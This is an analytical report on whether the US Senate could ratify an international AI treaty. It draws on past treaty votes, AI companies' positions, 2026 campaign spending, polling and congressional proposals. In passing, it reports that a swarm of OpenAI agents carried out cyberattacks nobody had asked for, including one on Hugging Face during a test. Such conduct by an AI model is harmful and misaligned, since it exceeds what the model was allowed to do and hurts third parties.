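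The industry had created less opposition than the 95 votes suggest. Some senators who wanted a climate treaty, including John Kerry, also voted for the resolution, and the industry's best-known advertising campaign began only after the vote. Business was also divided. The energy company Enron favored Kyoto because it expected to profit from selling natural gas and trading permits, but its support did not visibly win over any bloc of senators.

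### Why the results differed

| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote | 83–0 for the treaty | 74–26 for the treaty | 95–0 for conditions it did not meet; never submitted |
| Most affected companies | In favor | In favor | Against |
| Main cost to them | Replacing one product line | Forms and some inspections | More expensive energy |
| Substitutes | Expected in about five years | Not needed | Few cheap ones |
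| Trade penalties on outsiders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Terms for poorer rivals | Ten-year delay | Same as everyone | No limits |

A treaty can win support even if it exempts rivals at first. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and no senator voted against it. The delay mattered little because those countries used few CFCs and would face the same limits later. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a company could have moved a factory to China to escape the limits, and the treaty set no date for China to accept them.

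Low cost is the most likely common cause. It made the first two treaties acceptable to industry, and it would have made them easier for senators to accept even if no company had endorsed them. The three votes therefore can't show how much the companies' support added.

Industry support can still coincide with a fair number of Republican votes. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve the Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to another group of refrigerants. Of the 48 Republicans who voted, 21 supported it, or 44 percent, compared with 33 percent for New START. American manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and Congress had already ordered similar cuts in these refrigerants in 2020. Senators also voted 96 to 0 to declare that China should no longer count as a developing country under the treaty.

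An AI treaty along the lines of the MIRI draft would bind China from the start, which would address the main complaint in the Byrd-Hagel resolution. But its costs to industry look more like Kyoto's than the Montreal Protocol's. CFCs were 2% of DuPont's business, while frontier models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies could keep selling existing models but could not replace them with larger ones.

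Trade penalties would also work differently in an AI treaty. They helped the Chemical Weapons Convention in the Senate because they would have hurt American exporters if the United States had stayed out. Since the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, a ban on selling chips to countries outside an AI treaty would push other countries to join, but it would give American companies no similar reason to want the United States to join. A lighter treaty, based on audits and incident reports, would be much closer to the terms the chemical industry accepted.

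### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier." On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers by August 2. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

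The letter's signers want the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone could sign it while hoping nobody ever uses those tools. But IFP, a Washington think tank, reads the letter as a call for international coordination, which would make it the broadest support from inside the industry for something like a treaty. IFP recommends that the government use its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

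OpenAI, as a company, supported the open letter from frontier lab employees. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement." OpenAI did not say in the statement how fast would be too fast, or what it would give up.

A senator who doubts that the danger is real would learn more from researchers who give up well-paid jobs than from a long list of signatures, because signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed involves little risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a post quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

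### Amodei's conditions on China

In January 2026, Amodei still thought that slowing AI was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). He changed his position in an essay published on September 12.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

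1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, without waiting for competitors. That is some evidence of conviction, though it is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product.

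The essay's conditions on China are strict. It argues that American companies should slow down only as far as their lead allows, a limit that *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes and criticizes. The United States should sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the equipment to make them. It should crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). It should also stop unauthorized distillation, and AI companies should improve their security. Coordination with China should go ahead "to the extent this is possible," with serious attention to verification.

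The limit on slowing down rests on Amodei's warning that "unpaced" Chinese projects would pull ahead, so a treaty that actually bound China would remove the reason for it. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) still wants coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls."

The conditions are hard to reconcile with how much time Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the larger recent estimates put the American lead over China at no more than about nine months. American companies could not slow down for a year on their own without falling behind, unless tighter controls first widened the lead. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and so probably a deal with China.

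China has not welcomed the offer. According to Stan, its commerce ministry called the first essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony." *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It argues that Washington should instead use the threat of slowing China down to obtain limits on both countries. On that view, export controls could help bring about a treaty only if the United States were willing to bargain over them.

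The same conditions make Amodei more persuasive to hawkish senators. He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China," and Anthropic had been arguing for that position in Congress well before the essay. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before senators, called chips the most important factor that the United States could control. An endorsement of an agreement with China should reassure these senators more if it came from someone with that record than from a longtime advocate of a pause.

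Commercial interest weakens the signal, though. Anthropic competes with Chinese models, so restrictions on chips and distillation also protect its sales, as one Chinese researcher pointed out in Stan's account.

### Domestic rules and a treaty

Amodei's support for domestic rules is much more definite than his support for a treaty. His November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He writes in his first essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress," and in the second he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." By contrast, the MIRI draft would ban training runs larger than many that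 companies finished years ago.

Anthropic sounded more open to a halt in June, when it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a company can want the means to pause without wanting to use them now. But a senator could not infer from Anthropic's support for pacing that it would support a particular treaty. The only treaty Amodei has said the two countries could probably agree on is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which would not limit Anthropic's main business.

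*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI responded favorably within a day of the September essay. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had come out against slowing down two days earlier. These positions fit the companies' interests fairly closely. Leading developers could gain from a rule that spared them a costly race, whereas Nvidia sells the chips used in it. The chemical industry had no equally powerful member with a reason to oppose its convention.

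Developers' interest in a truce has limits too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares, while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A company expecting that much growth resembles the second version of the two-company example, in which a halt costs more than it saves. It would find a delay of a few months much easier to accept than a halt.

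David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. The charge has some merit because rich companies can more easily afford audits and evaluators, and the leader benefits if everyone has to slow down. The counterargument is that the proposed rules would burden frontier companies most, and that Anthropic adopted some of them before any law required it.

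The charge of regulatory capture would be less convincing against a treaty that stopped Anthropic from training its next model, because companies rarely seek control of rules to shrink their own business. A treaty would be easier to attack if it set its threshold just above the leading companies' current models and let them keep selling while newcomers had to stop. In either case, an accusation from one of Trump's advisers could lose the treaty some of the Republican votes it needs, even if the accusation is wrong.

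### Campaign spending in the 2026 midterms

Technology executives also helped build the case against slowing down. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper ad telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win. His firm became one of the industry's largest campaign donors in 2026.

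Most of the AI industry's election spending went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future, one of two rival networks, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. A national rulebook can be a sensible way to avoid fifty sets of rules, but supporting one with light regulation is also a way to block stronger laws.

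Public First wants tighter safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
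| Same primary | Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate race | Committees linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |

By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, of which $21.3 million (42 percent) went to Bores's race. (The figures in the table add up to slightly more.) Bores had co-written New York's main AI safety law. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's opponents of regulation gained little.

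Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. This is weak evidence that AI money hurt these candidates, because Republicans were losing close races across the country. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives totals that look worse for the industry, with nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races called, but they include the cryptocurrency industry's much larger spending.

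The two networks fought over American rules, not a treaty, and candidates who took Public First's side had not promised to let Chinese inspectors into data centers. But a senator who wanted to vote for a treaty would have less reason to fear retaliation from the industry than before the election. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, and even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

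### Would company support gain votes or cost them?

Support from AI companies would help most by giving senators one less reason to vote no. In 1988 and 1997, few senators had a large employer in their state urging them to reject the treaty before them. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accepted an AI treaty, opponents would find it harder to argue that it would ruin the industry, though they could still cite Nvidia and the investors behind Leading the Future.

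Companies also have knowledge that senators need, such as how quickly a hidden cluster could train a model and whether inspectors could examine a data center without copying its secrets. Their testimony on secrecy would be especially useful, because a company that could lose its most valuable property has strong reason to assess the risk carefully.

Endorsements from chief executives are riskier. Polls show widespread distrust of AI companies, and many Democrats have just campaigned against the industry. Annie Andrews, who won the South Carolina Senate seat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline." A senator with that history would not want to defend a vote by citing Altman's approval. Republicans who share Sacks's suspicions would take Amodei's enthusiasm as proof of regulatory capture.

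The effect of the companies' support would therefore depend on what they endorsed. If they backed a treaty that restricted their own plans, their support would be difficult to dismiss as self-serving. It would probably lose votes in both parties if the treaty exempted the current leading companies, or if the support came with an advertising campaign. The most useful precedent is from the chemical companies, which opened their plants for trial inspections before the Senate voted. AI companies could similarly let government teams test chip monitors in their data centers and publish the results. Senators could then judge the results without having to trust the companies.

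## Public opinion, protest movements and crises

Senators also have to win elections, and most voters want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. But people can agree with a goal without caring enough to change their vote or pay for it.

Suppose 64 percent of a state's voters favor a limit on AI and 36 percent oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters and 5 percent of the opponents would turn against a senator over the issue, the senator would lose 1.8 percent of the electorate by voting for the limit and 1.3 percent by voting against it, so siding with the minority is safer.

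### What Americans want

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, conducted in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

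Other surveys give results by party. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll on whether AI is now advanced enough to justify a pause. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked whether the government should keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to lead. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) covers whether voters wanted to coordinate with other countries or act alone. By mid-2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project founded by Newt Gingrich, had asked whether Americans trusted China's Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI.

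| Poll | Who answered | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | About 75% | About 50% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Pause development | 48% | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters |
| Gallup, 2025 | Adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% |
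| Pew, June 2026 | Adults | US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 43% | 34% | 54% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Registered voters | Coordinate with other countries | About half | About 60% | About 40% |
| America's New Majority Project, by mid-2024 | Americans | Do not trust China to comply | 74% | 66% | 82% |

Republican opinion matters most, because a treaty would need the votes of at least eleven Republican senators. Republican voters strongly support safety rules at home. They are much less keen on a pause or on working with other countries, and most want the United States to lead.

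The share of Americans who want a halt depends heavily on the alternatives in the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Politico's figure was 48 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop until their systems could be evaluated, while 47 percent chose slowing down. The two lower figures come from September 2026, when the news about AI was unusually alarming, so they probably reflect the wording more than a loss of concern.

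A June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters shows the same effect within one sample. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that respondents preferred required safeguards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. When those were the only two options, more chose a temporary ban than no rules. The institute supports safeguards and so has an interest in the first result, but the second shows how easily a pollster could produce a majority for either side by changing the alternative offered.

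Opposition to superintelligence is broader than support for a general pause. In a poll of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, 58 percent opposed letting companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The MIRI draft treaty also aims to stop such AI from being built, but a voter who shares that aim could still object to the draft's cap on training.

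Most voters favor caution on AI even when a poll question mentions competition with China. In a December 2025 survey reported in *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters chose careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority in April 2026 supported stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. Change Research works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, but Fox News does not, and both polls found majorities for caution.

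These questions concern American rules, which do not depend on China keeping its word. They also make caution sound financially painless. "Slower development" costs a voter nothing that month, but a cap on training could hurt retirement savings and jobs, which none of the questions mentioned.

There is less evidence on support for an international agreement, and it is mixed. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans considered US dominance in AI very important but preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern it. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 and found majorities in both parties for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. This was the closest any of these polls came to a question about an actual treaty. That treaty would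 not cover commercial AI, and none of the polls included a question about Chinese inspectors in American data centers.

### How opinion reaches senators

Just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, pollsters found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about it, so senators could not have learned much from their constituents. The thirteen Republicans who supported the treaty probably relied more on colleagues, generals and former officials.

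Public opinion can still influence a treaty vote if a minority cares intensely, because a few thousand people who write letters and vote in primaries may worry a senator more than a million who mildly agree in a poll. Senators also consider how a future opponent could use their vote against them. An ad accusing a senator of letting Chinese inspectors into American data centers would be effective in any year, while an ad attacking a vote against the treaty would work only if voters were already frightened.

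Few voters seem to have been frightened enough of AI for that in the 2026 midterms. AI came last of 13 issues in a September survey of 1,502 registered voters (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The survey's sponsor, a new group that Alex Bores launched after his defeat in New York, had good reason to hope for a higher ranking. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

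Some politicians had a different impression. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI "a major campaign issue all over the country," Newsweek reported. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said his constituents consistently raised it as one of their top concerns. Both men want Congress to act on AI, which may bias their impressions. But they may be partly right, because a voter who is angry about a nearby data center or worried about losing a job to AI might tell a pollster that the economy comes first. Even so, a senator elected for opposing data centers would not have a mandate for a treaty with China.

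About four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead on AI in a New York Times/Siena poll. As long as neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, senators have less reason to fear that a treaty would help the other party win elections.

### The test ban of 1963

During the 1950s, nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists in St. Louis collected baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive element that settles in bone. People could worry about fallout in their children's milk without understanding nuclear strategy. In 1957 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began running newspaper advertisements against testing. In November 1961 tens of thousands of women demonstrated in dozens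 of cities as Women Strike for Peace.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 added the fear of war. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Yet the US and Soviet governments were still haggling over the number of inspections in early 1963, and they resolved the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Negotiators were then able to finish the text in less than two weeks that July because talks on a ban had begun in 1958.

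Kennedy worked to build public support for the treaty rather than relying on public fear to get it through the Senate. Mail to Congress had been heavily against a test ban, so he encouraged Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and a founder of SANE, to organize a citizens' committee. The committee bought advertisements and recruited business, labor and religious leaders. By September, support in polls was around 80 percent.

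The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had blocked a complete ban, attached four safeguards to their support for this one:

- an active program of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume open-air tests quickly
- better equipment for detecting Soviet tests

Kennedy promised these in a letter to the Senate's leaders. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, had been doubtful about the treaty, but he read the letter aloud on the Senate floor and supported ratification. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19 on September 24, eleven months after the crisis.

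The citizens' campaign helped a president who already wanted a treaty, and the safeguards reassured senators whom fallout alone might not have persuaded. The combination worked because the treaty could stop the fallout, as parents wanted, while letting the military keep testing. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, almost all underground. With the fallout gone, the movement lost its most persuasive argument, and negotiators did not complete a full ban until 1996.

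Finke argues that a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war led governments to accept intrusive inspections, and that a similar belief about AI could do the same. The test ban does not fit this argument well. The United States and the Soviet Union chose a treaty without inspections in the year after they came closest to war. The inspections Finke cites came later, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept them. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to accept inspections at home, whereas both the United States and China would have to under an AI treaty.

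### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal for a mutual, verifiable freeze led to one of the largest protest movements in American history. As many as a million people rallied in New York's Central Park in June 1982. That fall, voters approved freeze referendums in nine of the ten states that held them.

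Congress was slower to support the freeze. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weakened version by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Three weeks later it voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. That October the Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside. In 1984 Walter Mondale, the Democratic nominee, supported a freeze and lost 49 states to President Reagan, who opposed it.

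Polls from those years help explain why such a popular idea had so little effect on the law. About 70 percent of Americans favored a freeze, but most opposed one if it would let the Soviets gain an advantage or cheat. Reagan's supporters could therefore oppose a freeze by raising concerns about the Soviets, without attacking the goal. House members could vote for the nonbinding resolution and then for the missile. A freeze would have saved taxpayers money, whereas a halt to AI training would have visible costs.

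Historians disagree about whether the freeze movement changed Reagan. Lawrence Wittner argues that it did, and the dates offer some support. In April 1982, as the movement gained support, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," and talks on long-range weapons opened that June. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had seen the movement as a threat to its weapons programs and to Reagan's reelection. In 1983, moderates in Congress also agreed to vote for the MX missile only if the administration took a more flexible position in the arms talks, and public pressure made that bargain easier to strike.

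Other historians give more weight to Reagan's own views or to the war scares of 1983. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Beth Fischer stresses events that autumn, including a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack. Reagan also responded to the fear of nuclear war by proposing a missile defense program in March 1983, which some of his aides saw as a way to take the initiative back from the freeze movement.

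The movement probably hastened the talks and softened Reagan's language. It does much less to explain the INF Treaty, because the protests had faded by the time Gorbachev took power, and the breakthrough depended on his concessions. By then Reagan, a known hawk, could sign without seeming to give in to protesters. A movement for an AI treaty would face a similar difficulty with President Trump, who might begin talks to calm the public but would want the credit.

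### The alarm of September 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The attack did not dominate debate in Congress at the time, but it became an urgent issue in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out that week.

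| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
| September 9 | OpenAI urges members of Congress to pass a safety law |
| September 10 | News breaks of talks on a bill among Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| September 13 | House Speaker Mike Johnson warns against smothering innovation |
| September 14 | Trump calls fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX" |
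| September 15 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their bill |

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that people close to the Klobuchar talks said Coxon's resignation was the main reason for their bill. Their account suggests an incident may need someone credible to explain it. Both parties were involved in the talks, since John Thune led the Senate's Republican majority.

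The push for a quick law lasted only a few weeks. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Johnson had signaled the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. Congress had passed no federal law on AI by October 30, according to Mousicos, and AI bills were still in committee in December.

Attention lasted longer than the chance to legislate. In November House members launched their AI safety caucus, and in December Sanders and Elissa Slotkin were still calling for a pause. It is hard to tell how much of this attention carried over from September, because after the midterms the Democrats were also preparing to run both chambers and looking for an agenda.

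Public attitudes toward AI barely changed. In late September, 53 percent of Americans said in a Quinnipiac University poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure had been 55 percent in March, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Most of the worry therefore predated the events of September, which changed how urgently legislators treated it.

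The White House announced its channel with China for AI incidents that same month, but nobody has shown that the alarm produced it. The alarm cannot have caused the two countries' talks on AI, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold them. The channel resembles the direct line that Washington and Moscow agreed to in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages traveled, and neither arrangement needed a Senate vote.

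### Whether a crisis leads to a treaty or a race

Solender observes that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises, and cites three large laws that Congress passed after the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. These laws are limited evidence that a crisis would win enough support for a treaty. Each needed at most 60 votes in the Senate, while a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting. Many supporters of one of the laws, which spent $280 billion on semiconductors and research, promoted it as a way to compete with China, so a crisis can also lead both parties to support competition rather than restraint.

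| Crisis | What Americans feared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, 1957 | A rival had taken the lead | More money for missiles, space and science |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A war that neither government wanted | The direct line and the test ban, but also a large Soviet missile buildup |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | A rival's intentions | Carter shelved SALT II, and military spending rose |
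| AI incidents and warnings, 2026 | Loss of control over American companies' own systems | Bills but no law, and a channel for incidents with China |

Four cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that a crisis's effect on support for a treaty depends largely on whom people blame. An accident that frightens both the US and Chinese governments would give them a common problem. If Americans blamed China for an attack, they would see the danger of AI more vividly but find China's promises harder to believe.

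These effects can work against each other. In the earlier comparison between racing and a treaty, a senator who put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 1 percent would accept the treaty only if Chinese dominance were less than 4 percent as bad as the catastrophe. If a crisis raised the senator's estimate of the risk to 10 percent, that threshold would rise to 40 percent, making the treaty far more attractive. If the same crisis also raised the estimated chance of successful cheating from 15 to 45 percent, the threshold would rise only to about 13 percent, so the crisis would still help the treaty, but much less.

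Presidents also influence which lesson people draw. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told Americans that they shared an interest in survival with the Soviets. In September 2026 Trump dismissed the danger and said Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent worried more about AI acting on its own. A president who wanted a race could direct the worry about misuse at China.

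Even if a crisis increased support for a treaty, negotiators would have little time to write one. Kennedy needed eleven months to get from the missile crisis to a Senate vote, even though he had five years of talks behind him and a text that avoided the hardest question. After the September alarm, Congress had only a few weeks before the recess. If negotiators began work on inspections, chip counts and a training limit only after the next alarm, they would almost certainly miss the period when senators were most willing to act.

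## Building a coalition among groups that disagree

Before the next alarm about AI, a treaty's supporters would also have to work out which groups will vote for which text. That is hard because people want limits on AI for different reasons and would write quite different rules. Some fear human extinction, while others worry about layoffs, China's armed forces or chatbots that harm children.

Groups that disagree can block a treaty more easily than they can enact one. A blocking coalition only has to agree on what to stop, while an enacting coalition has to agree on a particular text and have the votes to pass it. In a full Senate, approving a treaty takes 67 votes but defeating one takes only 34, and those 34 senators can want opposite things. When the Treaty of Versailles failed for the last time in March 1920, its 35 opponents included both Democrats loyal to Wilson and Republicans who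 wanted no League of Nations at all.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out. That looks like near-unanimous support for regulating AI, but the moratorium's opponents had little in common:

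- Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, wanted to protect children's safety laws and her state's law against AI copies of musicians' voices.
- Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and many Republican governors objected to Washington overriding the states.
- Josh Hawley of Missouri, also a Republican, saw a giveaway to large technology companies.
- Democrats mostly wanted more regulation. In a letter to Democratic colleagues that November, Markey and Warren (2025) listed deepfakes, electricity prices, discrimination by algorithms and the treatment of workers among the problems that states needed to address.

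The margin also overstates how many senators disliked the moratorium. Two days before the vote, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exemptions. Blackburn then backed out, and once the moratorium was sure to lose, Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

For example, suppose 40 senators want strict federal rules, 25 want to leave AI to the states, and 35 like the moratorium. The first two groups will provide 65 votes to remove it. Once the other 35 see that it will lose, they gain nothing by defending an unpopular provision, so the final count may be close to 100. But if someone proposes strict federal rules the next day, only 40 senators will support them.

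The vote therefore doesn't show that 67 senators would support a treaty. Removing the moratorium left the law as it was, which every group could accept, whereas a treaty would change the law. Senators who voted to protect the states might even object to a treaty, because it and the statute carrying it out would override conflicting state laws. The vote also didn't concern China, inspectors or the size of training runs.

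It did not even settle the future of state AI laws. By November 2025, President Trump had endorsed an attempt to add the moratorium to the annual defense bill, as Markey and Warren complained. Congress left it out, but the idea of overriding state laws returned in 2026 as part of bipartisan bills.

The vote is better evidence that Republican senators will oppose large technology companies when they have political cover, which Republican governors and child-safety groups provided in this case. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the one senator who voted to keep the moratorium, was not indifferent to AI's dangers. In September 2026 he disputed Trump's claim that warnings about AI were a hoax, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), though he wanted the industry to take the lead in regulating itself.

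### Bills and letters in Congress

Members of Congress produced many proposals on AI in 2026. The table lists the main ones, with their latest reported status.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department program to test advanced AI | Senators Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | In committee; the sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Companies test for catastrophic risks and report them | Senators Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) and Cruz (R) | Talks stalled in late September |
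| Frontier Act, on companies' public safety plans | Representatives Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | No floor vote |
| "Kill switch" for powerful models | Representatives Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | No floor vote |
| Ban on superintelligence | Senator Sanders (I) and Representative Casar (D) | Unveiled on September 23 |
| Pause on the most advanced models | Senator Slotkin (D) | Announced on December 7 |
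| Letter seeking a formal agreement with China | Senator Van Hollen and 16 other Democrats | Sent on September 23 |
| Letter seeking regular AI talks with China | Representatives Meeks, Bera, Jacobs and 26 other Democrats | Sent on September 18 |

The four bills with sponsors from both parties would regulate AI in the United States, while both letters about China came only from Democrats. The closest thing to an exception is the Problem Solvers Caucus's letter urging Trump to coordinate with China on testing and incident reporting. A senator's record on domestic AI bills is therefore a poor guide to how they would vote on a treaty.

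**The letter from 17 senators** is the most direct evidence of support in the Senate. The senators wanted Trump to negotiate rules with Xi on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, along with technical ways to verify compliance. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They cited US-Soviet arms agreements as a precedent and said that talks with China should not delay stronger rules at home.

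Seventeen senators made up a little over a third of the Democratic caucus at the time. Even if all of them voted for a treaty, it would need 50 more votes. They also endorsed negotiations rather than a specific treaty text, and because the wording was "consider," a senator could sign without supporting a pause. Some senators who did not sign may be open to an agreement, though.

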